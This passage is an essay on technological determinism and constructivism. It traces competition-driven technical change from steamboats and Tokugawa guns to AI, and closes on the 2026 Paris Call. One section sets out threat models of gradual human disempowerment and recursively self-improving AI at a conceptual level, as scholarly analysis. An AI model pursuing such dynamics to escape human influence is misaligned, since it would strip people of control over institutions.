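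The case is more like that of Darwin and Wallace, who had read some of the same works, than that of Mexico and Mesopotamia, which developed without contact. It shows that once one laboratory has demonstrated a capability, others with similar chips and staff and knowledge of the same research can reproduce it within months. It is much weaker evidence that they would all have developed it by early 2025 if OpenAI had never announced o1.

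The companies also made different choices about product design and release. OpenAI sold o1 as a separate model, while Anthropic built one model that could either answer immediately or reason first. DeepSeek let anyone download and modify R1, which OpenAI did not allow with o1. Reinforcement learning required neither policy, and the choice between them largely determines who can remove a model's safeguards.

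## Close studies, long-run studies and the role of competition

The inventors of the steamboat disagreed about how to propel it, yet within a few decades steam navigation was common on several continents. A historian who studies the inventors will see open choices, but over the whole century will see steam replacing sail. How fixed the course of technology looks may therefore depend on how long a period one studies. This would weaken the constructivist argument against determinism, which assumed that what is true of single episodes is also true of the long run.

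### Who finds that machines make history

In 1988 Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology by historians, philosophers and sociologists, and found no consensus on determinism. Philosophers were its most enthusiastic advocates. Some business historians also thought that technology had determined the structure of the modern company, while labor historians described workers who changed or rejected the machines that managers brought in, or blunted their effects. Chandler's work on the railroads and Noble's on machine tools illustrate the contrast.

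But Misa thought scale mattered more than discipline. Authors who took a macro perspective, looking at large structures and long periods, described machines as causing historical change. Those who took a micro perspective, following particular people and workshops, did not, and Misa thought their approach made such an account impossible.

This finding is about authors, and it has several possible explanations. Some effects of technology may become visible only over a long period. Authors who write about whole centuries may also leave out the people who made the decisions, which leaves technology as the only explanation for what happened. Or scholars may choose the scale that suits what they already believe. Misa later recommended studying the level in between, where trade associations and standards bodies connect companies to the wider economy. SEMATECH, which coordinated American chipmakers,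 is the kind of institution he had in mind.

Constructivists knew that close studies were incomplete. Pinch and Bijker adopted three stages of research from Collins, the last of which was to relate the content of an artifact to the wider society. They gave this stage only a short passage, suggesting that a group's social and political situation shapes its values and so the meaning it gives an artifact. When they surveyed where colleagues studied scientific knowledge, they named the laboratory, the controversy and the scientific paper, all small settings. The bicycle study likewise covers riders and makers in detail but hardly mentions the industrial economy that supplied the makers with steel tubes and customers. Later constructivist work, such as Bijker's study of the electricity companies, did more to connect artifacts to the wider society, but it still took one case at a time.

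### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes tried to explain how both kinds of study could be right. He wrote about large technical systems, such as electricity networks, which include companies, laws and trained people as well as machines. He argued that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but that the balance shifts as the system grows, because it gains **technological momentum**. This inertia comes from money already spent on specialized equipment, skills that took years to learn, and the interests of everyone who makes a living from the system.

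One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF. Its engineers learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, for fertilizer and then for explosives in the First World War. After the war the company had plants and specialists in high-pressure chemistry and looked for other ways to use them. It made methanol in the 1920s and then, as part of the combine IG Farben, gasoline from coal. When oil became cheap, this gasoline could not compete, and in December 1933 Hitler's government signed a contract guaranteeing the combine a price for it. Nobody had planned this in 1913, but at each step the company had strong reasons to use the plants and specialists it already had.

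Hughes placed momentum between determinism and constructivism, and it describes the history of many systems better than either. It also partly supports determinism, because a system that people could once have shaped may later influence what they do. But momentum is a property of individual systems, so it helps to explain why BASF kept to high-pressure chemistry and not why so many countries built electricity networks. If anything, it favors established technologies over new ones. Technology would have a long-run direction only if some process also broke momentum, so that railroads replaced canals even though canal companies had money, skills and friends in government.

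### Traffic jams and gases

Dafoe argued that anyone who reasons from single episodes to the long run risks the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the properties of its parts. A traffic jam, for example, can move backward although every car in it moves forward. If cars in the jam stand 8 meters apart and one pulls away from the front every two seconds, the front of the jam moves backward at 4 meters a second. A driver could describe her own journey accurately without revealing that the jam moved backward.

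His other example is Boyle's law. At a constant temperature, the pressure *p* and the volume *V* of a gas obey

*p* × *V* = constant

If a piston squeezes a gas into half the space, the pressure doubles. The molecules move in every direction and no single molecule has a pressure, but an engineer can predict the gauge reading without following any of them.

These examples are enough to refute the inference, but they do not show that technology has a direction. A gas is predictable only where the motions of its molecules average out, and technical choices sometimes do not average out. Arthur showed that under increasing returns, a few early accidents can determine the outcome in a whole market. Whether many contingent choices add up to a predictable whole therefore depends on what connects them, which we cannot learn from an analogy.

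A constructivist can also reply that a macro pattern without a mechanism explains nothing. If factories have become more mechanized for two centuries, attributing this to technology's tendency to mechanize only restates the trend. Callon and Latour made a related demand in 1981. They denied that there was any separate level above the actors, so anyone who believes in a force that acts on whole societies should be able to identify the people through whom it acts.

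I think this demand is fair, though a little too strong.

Physicists used Boyle's law long before they agreed on the molecular explanation for it. The explanation let them work out when the law fails, as it does at very high pressures, where the molecules take up much of the space. A determinist needs a mechanism for the same reason, to work out when to expect technology to escape people's control and when not to.

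### How competition could supply a direction

Dafoe's proposed mechanism is **military-economic adaptationism**, the hypothesis that competition between states and firms selects technologies and so gives long-run change a direction nobody chose. It resembles Darwin's theory, with societies and their technologies in place of organisms, and it needs three conditions:

1. Societies differ in their technologies and in the institutions that go with them.
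2. The differences last, because people pass them on or copy them.
3. Some of the differences affect who wins wars and grows rich, and competition is strong enough for this to matter.

Where these conditions hold, technologies that bring military or economic advantage become more common, whether or not people like them. Farming may be an example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and farmers displaced or absorbed most of their neighbors.

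A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that societies which adopt some technology hold 10 percent of the world's output and grow at 2 percent a year, while those that refuse it grow at 1 percent. After *t* years the adopters' share is

0.1 × 1.02<sup>*t*</sup> / (0.1 × 1.02<sup>*t*</sup> + 0.9 × 1.01<sup>*t*</sup>)

After nineteen years, the period that Pinch and Bijker gave to the invention of the safety bicycle, the share has risen only to about 12 percent. It is about 23 percent after 100 years and 94 percent after 500, though nobody has changed their mind. A historian who studied any one of these societies would be right to find people making a real choice and keeping to it, and a historian of the whole period would also be right to find the technology taking over the world. This is one way to make sense of Misa's finding.

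Leaders seldom wait 500 years for such a process to finish. If they see a neighbor lose a war or fall into poverty, they may adopt the winner's technology before the same happens to them. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, because leaders act on foresight instead of waiting to be defeated. Suppose that each year, refusers who produce 1 percent of the group's remaining output adopt the technology. The adopters then reach half of world output after about 45 years, instead of 223. Vicarious selection is faster but less reliable, because leaders can misread why a rival succeeded and copy the wrong thing.

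If the hypothesis is right, people should have more room for choice where competition is weak, as in an isolated country, and in technologies that matter little for war or wealth. The technologies that survive should be those that make societies powerful, whether or not they make people happy. A state that holds back alone should find itself at a disadvantage, but an agreement among all the serious competitors could remove the pressure. Dafoe also treats the hypothesis as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which allows for other kinds of selection. Selection by the tastes of Victorian cyclists would be another case, so the theory has a place for constructivist studies too.

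The calculation also reveals a weakness in the hypothesis. The refusers' share shrinks, but they don't get poorer. Their output grows to 2.7 times its original level after 100 years and about 145 times after 500. Economic growth elsewhere does not force them to give anything up unless their richer neighbors can conquer them, outbid them for resources or tempt their children away. The Amish refuse to own cars, yet their numbers have roughly doubled every twenty years under the protection of a state with a modern army. Much of the hypothesis therefore depends on military competition.

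### Two centuries of adoption

Dafoe proposed this mechanism without testing it. Milner and Solstad tested a closely related idea in their 2021 article *Technological Change and the International System*. They began with the observation that most countries import most of their technology, and that new technology usually faces opposition at home from existing industries that lobby against it and workers who fear for their jobs. They cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

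A government can give in to these interests with little harm when no rivals threaten it, but otherwise it risks falling behind states that could attack or coerce it. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." His statement is an example of vicarious selection, and it supports the suspicion that competition, as well as borrowing, made Soviet factories resemble capitalist ones.

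Milner and Solstad expected technologies to spread faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, since more governments would then have to worry about their position. They examined twenty technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries, and found that countries did adopt technology faster under those conditions. They describe the effect of changes in concentration as "temporally causal", and they also found that government policies to promote technology were related to concerns about rising competition.

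This is good evidence that rivalry between states affects many technologies at once, which no study of a single machine could have shown. But the effective sample is small. Although the data include more than 90,000 observations of adoption, there is only one international system, so the concentration of power in a given year is the same for Norway as for Japan. Two centuries contain only a handful of large changes in the balance of power, and wars and changes in trade accompanied many of them. Adoption may also affect the concentration of power, since countries that are quick to adopt railroads and steel become more powerful, which can make power less concentrated.

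Even if rivalry speeds up adoption, it doesn't necessarily determine the direction of technological change. Milner and Solstad studied adoption rather than invention, and they set aside why some technologies spread faster than others. They also chose technologies that had turned out to be important, so their data can't show what people tried and abandoned. Fear of rivals may lead a government to build railroads ten years sooner, but it doesn't explain why engineers had developed railroads or why the government chose a particular gauge.

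A better test of direction would compare two groups of technologies, those that help a state fight or trade and those that don't. If rivalry speeds up the spread of steel and telegraphs but not of pianos, it is probably changing which technologies societies have as well as how soon they have them.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan seems to offer a counterexample. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese had taken up firearms in the sixteenth century and then stopped using them for more than 200 years. If a country could go back from guns to swords, even military technology would be easier to refuse than determinists think.

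Historians of Japan have rejected this story, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their findings. Rulers did restrict the carrying of swords, mainly to distinguish warriors from everyone else, but villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting their crops. The villages of Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200.

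Shooting at people became rare. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers that neither would use guns against the other. Villagers in revolt sometimes fired guns, but as signals. The villages also closely watched who had guns. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it judged him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody more trustworthy.

Guns also stopped improving. The Japanese knew of the flintlock by the 1640s, but they went on using matchlocks, which the shooter fires with a burning cord. The shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, restricted who could make guns and for whom. *Putting the genie back in the barrel* (part 4)* (2021)

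 quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that peace had not made them irrelevant. The two explanations are easier to combine than this suggests. A government could hold back its gunsmiths for two centuries only because it had defeated its rivals at home and faced none abroad that was ready to punish it.

That changed in 1853, when American warships arrived and Japan had to end its isolation. Romanchev (2024) describes how the government tried to modernize its forces, and how large numbers of weapons entered the country. The Japanese used them against one another in the civil war that accompanied the Meiji Restoration of 1868, rather than against foreigners.

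On the corrected facts, Japan fits Dafoe's conditions quite well. Military technology stagnated when competition was weak and changed quickly when competition returned. The case also gives constructivists some support, because the same kind of gun was a weapon to one group and a farm tool to another, and this difference lasted far longer than any disagreement about bicycles. The period of stagnation may be a brief exception in a theory of world history, but it lasted two centuries, or some eight generations.

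This explanation risks fitting every outcome, because researchers can infer that competition was strong whenever a technology spread and weak whenever it did not. They can avoid this circular reasoning only by measuring competition separately from its supposed results, as Milner and Solstad did with the concentration of power.

### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He reported about 160 candidates, many of which still needed analysis, and describes a selection in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

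Some of the delays look like oversights. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had begun or considered.

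Many of these cases are weak evidence against adaptationism. One is a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's findings contradict. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of gasoline cars and their appeal for touring, but the short range of electric cars would have made them poor for touring whatever their image. Teller's bomb would have had few targets that smaller bombs could not destroy. A real counterexample would be a case in which people refused a technology that offered a serious advantage over a serious rival.

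In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and several countries abandoned nuclear weapons programs. An adaptationist could point out that some of the countries that stopped, such as South Korea, had American protection and so did not need a bomb. But Sweden also stopped, and it belonged to no alliance. Competition has kept nuclear weapons in existence, but it has not determined how many states have them. Treaties and domestic politics seem to have affected that number a good deal.

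Biological weapons are a harder case for Dafoe. The United States renounced them in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its program. If competition punished every refusal, the United States should have suffered for its own, but the Soviet Union collapsed instead. States compete with thousands of technologies at once, so a state can do without one useful weapon, or waste money on a useless one, and still outcompete its rivals. Competition probably constrains broad capabilities, such as making steel or generating electricity, much more tightly than it constrains any particular device.

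Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint has been. The dangerous weapons that governments built are better known than those they declined to build, and historians may assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. The argument is plausible, but someone collecting cases of restraint can make the opposite mistake and count every failed proposal as one. To find out how often people hold back, researchers would have to start from a list of promising proposals drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes, and see what happened to each.

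In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that premodern societies should count as evidence too. The essay quotes Heilbroner, who had limited his determinism mainly to the capitalist era. Maas replies that nobody has found a principled way to decide which societies were technological enough to count. He is also wary of using survival as the test, because some Bronze Age states fell to rivals that lacked their technology, and because historians know most about societies that left durable remains.

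His warning about survivorship bias is important, because adaptationism becomes unfalsifiable if scholars infer that a technology was advantageous merely because its users survived. But Heilbroner's distinction still limits what the premodern cases can prove. They show that societies with little contact can take different technical paths for a very long time, which is weaker evidence that countries could do so today, when they trade in the same markets and watch one another's weapons.

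Maas does not expect restraint to be easy. He found that states and companies were more likely to hold back on their own when a project needed years of work without any profitable use along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In the first case, a rival that presses on gains nothing for a long time. He thought all three features were absent or weaker in AI, which companies can sell at nearly every stage of its development.

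## Self-reinforcing AI dynamics and what the rejection cost

In a self-reinforcing AI dynamic, the development or use of AI raises the pressure or the capacity for more of it. A small example is a company that can sell AI at nearly every stage of its development and spend the income on the next stage. Writers on AI risk have described three larger loops of this kind, and long-term spending contracts can add to all of them. The loops look much like the runaway technology that worried Ellul and Winner, but few of the people describing them come from STS.

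### Competition that punishes slow adopters

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies to hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do. A firm whose managers check every purchase and investment will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and may lose customers. Investors then move money to the faster firm, developers use some of that money to improve AI, and the next firm has even more reason to adopt it. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. This argument applies Dafoe's adaptationism to one technology, and the paper cites him.

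They also describe an effect that begins before AI is good enough to do the work. If a company expects AI to take over a task, it has less reason to train people for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. A few years later there are fewer skilled people, so AI looks better by comparison.

Profits are a poor measure of the penalty for waiting. When every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to customers. Their profits then don't rise, but a firm that hadn't cut its costs would be in trouble. To measure the penalty, researchers would have to follow the firms that waited.

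### AI that speeds up AI research

The second loop is the oldest. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. AI now does part of this work, but speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole by less. If AI makes a share *a* of research *k* times as fast, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

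1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *k*)

If AI does four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that share instantly, research would go only five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. Much of that fifth may be waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

Better planning could ease this limit. If the remaining fifth were all computing time, and AI designed experiments that needed half as much of it, the overall speedup would rise from 3.6 to about 5.6. But a laboratory also has to decide which problems are worth working on, and AI may not speed that up as much.

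Whether the loop accelerates also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and any number of doublings would fit into four years. This pattern couldn't continue indefinitely, because chips and electricity are limited. If each further doubling requires 2.5 times as much research, each takes longer than the last, and the fifth takes more than two years.

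People could also interrupt the loop. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's 2025 model of self-improving AI assumes that limited resources would be the only outside disturbance to the process, as *Why do we need social singularity?* points out. A new law or a strike by engineers would break that assumption.

### Institutions that need people less

The third loop is the main subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

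1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Losses in one institution spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to lobby governments.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

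The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. If most of that went to the owners of AI instead, governments would tax the owners and depend less on the workers. A ruler with automated forces would also not have to worry about soldiers and police officers refusing orders.

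Norway complicates this premise. It has enormous oil income and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Institutions may outlast the government's need for the people who built them. This form of path dependence suggests that countries with strong institutions would lose them slowly, if at all. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so the comparison tests only part of the argument.

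The paper also explains why obvious remedies might fail. If a government replaced lost wages by paying everyone an income, citizens who once funded the government would depend on it, which would give it economic leverage over them.

### Spending that companies have already promised

Money already promised can keep all three loops going. Bareis and Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found that each government presented AI as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* reports their argument that such visions reinforce themselves, because investments must then earn returns and promises must be kept. Companies commit themselves in a similar way when they sign long-term contracts for data centers, chips and electricity.

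Such contracts change what it makes sense to do later. Suppose a company has promised to pay $10 million a year for a data center that costs another $2 million a year to run. If the center brings in only $5 million, the company loses $7 million by running it and $10 million by closing it. The company will therefore keep running the center, even though a company with no such contract would stay out.

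This is close to what Hughes meant by technological momentum. BASF's high-pressure plants also gave the company a reason to look for more products to make under pressure. Companies that owe such payments have a strong reason to oppose any law that would slow their sales. But creditors can renegotiate, and bankrupt companies have left many half-built projects. The commitments also do little to determine how the chips are used, since a data center can run a drug-discovery program as well as a chatbot.

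### Structural risk

If no single company controls these loops, blaming one may not help much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made this point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, when most analysts still divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's situation and incentives, and how existing incentives shape the technology. They use the example of an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

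For the first direction, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the example of the railroads of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced Europe's armies to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railroads mattered.

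Their account of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 shows the second direction more clearly. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

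This example doesn't fit the paper's own standard for structural risk well. The standard is that changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk much the same, but one decision to leave the brake enabled would probably have saved the pedestrian. The pressure explains why nobody made that decision, and why a rival's engineers might have been tempted to disable the brake too. Most disasters mix bad incentives with bad judgment, so structural risk works better as a set of questions than as a separate category of accident.

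Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for historians and social scientists to join the discussion because answering structural questions requires people who know how institutions go wrong without anyone wanting it. They complained that social scientists outside economics had been "slow to pay attention to AI".

### What the rejection may have cost

STS had spent decades studying technology and institutions together, so its scholars were obvious candidates. The claim that rejecting determinism was costly has three parts:

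- **Theory.** STS stopped developing theories of technology's long-run direction.
- **Dismissal.** "Determinism" became a reason to set such theories aside without examining them.
- **Absence.** The scholars who best knew how machines and institutions shape each other were missing when people began to reason about AI.

About twenty-five years ago, Winner made the first complaint in an essay quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. He granted that the new methods were useful for reconstructing past choices, but he called notions such as contingency, interpretive flexibility and actor networks "distinctly impotent" when applied to matters still undecided.

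Large-scale work on technical change became a minority interest, but it did not stop. Hughes and Misa continued to work at that scale, and in 2018 the historian Johan Schot and his colleague Laur Kanger published a theory of "deep transitions" that is explicitly about the direction of technical change over centuries. The rejection of determinism was not necessarily the reason such work was uncommon. Historians and anthropologists in other fields also lost interest in grand theories in the 1980s, although they had not been studying the social construction of technology.

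*Gradual Disempowerment* cites about seventy works, none by Winner, Ellul, Hughes, Pinch, Bijker or Latour. For long-run theory, it relies on Dafoe's article on determinism, research into cultural evolution, and political scientists who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

The list is weaker evidence than it first appears that STS had nothing to offer, because Ellul and Winner did offer a theory of technology out of control. Winner's reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to the available means, would have suited the argument very well. If AI researchers had searched the field and found only case studies, they should still have come across these older books, so the simpler explanation is that they never read much STS. A defender of the claim could answer that outsiders were less likely to hear of Ellul once the field taught him mainly as a mistake,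 and the list fits that explanation too.

The same list does include some scholars of institutions, such as Anthony Giddens on social structure, Charles Tilly on how states formed, and Michael Lipsky on the discretion of officials who deal with the public. STS scholars had written a great deal about AI, mostly about biased algorithms, surveillance and badly paid labor, but they were absent from this particular discussion.

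That absence probably slowed the research. Kulveit and colleagues ask for histories of similar dynamics in past technological transitions, and for ways to recognize the point beyond which people can no longer correct a system. Hughes's history of electricity networks attempts the first, and his idea of momentum bears directly on the second, so people who knew his work could have saved them time.

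### How critics have answered

The charge of dismissal is easier to test, because several recent authors use STS ideas to criticize arguments about AI risk. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev examine three manifestos. In one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity and calls for an international "off switch". In another, the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed up AI and keep regulators away. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute asks researchers to serve marginalized communities and refuse harmful systems.

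Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three groups deterministic. To their credit, they apply the label to the third group, whose politics many STS scholars share. They also show that people who agree on almost nothing else can each present the future as a narrow path that only their own program would change.

But a warning that something will happen *unless* people act is a strange kind of determinism. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die young doesn't deny that the patient has a choice. The institute's warning also rests on the claim that competition gives companies and countries powerful incentives to build superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev report this claim without testing it.

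They consider the objection that catastrophic risks may be impossible to observe until it is too late. They reply that nuclear regulators improved their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and that AI regulators could learn in the same way. They then concede that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it, but choose not to pursue the question, even though their case for governing by experience depends on the answer.

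The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička engages more closely with *Gradual Disempowerment* in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he calls it technologically deterministic. He objects that its feedback loops only ever make things worse, while real societies push back. He expects workers whose livelihoods depend on AI to clash with those it displaces, and he mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023.

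This objection is serious but only partly fair. People can resist in the scenario, but automated police and growing corporate wealth would weaken their resistance. Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist new machines than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. The writers did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI, but studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when that need disappears.

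So one of these works uses "deterministic" partly as a substitute for examining the argument, while the other uses it to introduce an examination. Dafoe's argument from competition also appeared in *Science, Technology & Human Values*, a leading STS journal, so the field does not seem to have refused to consider it. Distrust of AI companies might explain the quicker dismissals just as well.

### Slow diffusion

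The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case against the loops in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They reject technological determinism and expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use those products. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had also rearranged their factories, which took a generation. On this view, AI research could accelerate a great deal while hospitals and ministries changed at their usual speed.

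Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to have jobs supervising AI, and they doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. The self-driving car industry supports that doubt. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

Slower diffusion gives people more time to choose, but they may not choose differently. Electricity took decades to spread and still reached almost everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* already describes a slow process, so slower diffusion would mainly postpone it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but military AI is where competition is hardest to regulate and where Dafoe's hypothesis is strongest.

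### Does it matter who gains from inevitability?

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) examine how talk of inevitability serves the people who spread it. They describe five "decoys", including inevitability and safety, that draw critics' attention away from how a small network of companies and investors gathers money, chips and influence. If everybody believes that a certain future is coming, risky investments look necessary, and a missed deadline only postpones the expected date. They argue that well-meaning critics help sustain this belief when they debate how to soften a future they treat as inevitable.

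Knowing who gains from a claim helps a listener judge how far to trust those people's word. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that an AI executive would call AI's progress inevitable if it were, and a 90 percent chance if it were not. A listener who began with even odds should move only to about 51 percent after hearing the executive say so. Exposing the executive's interest therefore takes the listener back to roughly even odds but gives no reason to disbelieve the claim, so other evidence has to settle the question.

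Interests can also matter because people who gain from a prediction may help fulfill it, as with belief in an AI race.

AI companies compete, but they also invest in one another and share data centers, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done. In the most useful part of the decoys paper, Vertesi and colleagues conclude that investors and executives help arrange this competition and profit from the story of a race, which lets them push their employees harder. If they are right, the first loop is less inevitable than it seems, and tax or antitrust law could change it. But the evidence is incomplete. Firms can share a data center and still compete for customers, and American investors did not keep DeepSeek's R1 out of the market in 2025.

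They are less convincing when they play down the technology. They write that AI is bringing massive social change, but not because the technology produces unprecedented outcomes, and they refer to a "sloppy video generator". But they treat debate about what AI can do as a decoy, so they are poorly placed to judge how much of the change the technology causes.

They argue that removing one powerful person or company would not stop the network, and that investors and boards severely constrain even famous chief executives. On this point, their account is surprisingly close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche. Both describe a process that no single participant can redirect, although their account locates the cause in finance rather than in technology.

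### What constructivist tools add to each loop

Their work also shows that constructivist concepts can be useful to people who take the loops seriously:

- **Competition.** The idea of relevant social groups helps an analyst find out what companies are competing *over*. Uber's engineers felt real pressure, but it was pressure to give a smooth demonstration ride to their boss. A regulator who required companies to publish their braking records might have turned the same rivalry toward safety.
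- **AI research.** Collins's experimenters' regress shows where this loop could mislead its own participants. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so people can tell whether an AI has produced a good one. Nobody has such a test for whether a research program is promising, and if AI systems also judge one another's work, an error could pass for progress.
- **Institutions that need people less.** Akrich's idea of a script directs attention to what a system leaves its users able to do. A benefits office may let its staff overrule an AI's decision or only confirm it. Both offices would count as having human oversight, but officials in the second have already lost their influence.
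- **Spending commitments.** Actor-network theory suggests following the contracts, power lines and chip deliveries that hold an arrangement together. This can reveal a point on which everyone depends, such as a single chip supplier, where a government could intervene without having to persuade every company.

These tools help to show where people could intervene in a loop, but not whether enough people will do so while their rivals look on.

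### The Paris Call

In November 2026 some of those rivals tried to agree. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Its signers committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The table lists those who signed on November 9, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and some who did not.

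| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | United States, China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, DeepSeek |

Four civil-society organizations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French international-relations institute Ifri.

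*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers promised shutdown mechanisms. But they agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

If adaptationism is right, competitors should sign commitments that barely constrain them and avoid promises that would let a rival get ahead. The Call fits this prediction well. Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely with Google, so either would take a real risk by promising to delay a model while Google remained free to release one, and neither made that promise. The two countries with the most to lose from falling behind each other did not take part.

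The Call also fits a more hopeful account. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same text even though they are direct rivals. Agreements often begin with vague promises, and a shared method of testing models would make a stricter promise easier to check later. The signatures fit both accounts because nobody has had to give anything up yet. If a signer held back a profitable model because it had failed a shared test, while Google sold a similar one, that would be strong evidence for the hopeful account.

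Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a case of successful cooperation. The countries that signed it agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. This made refusing expensive, so competition began to give countries a reason to join. Chemical companies could also expect to sell substitutes, which made agreement easier. The Paris Call is open to new signers, but so far a company gives up nothing by staying out.
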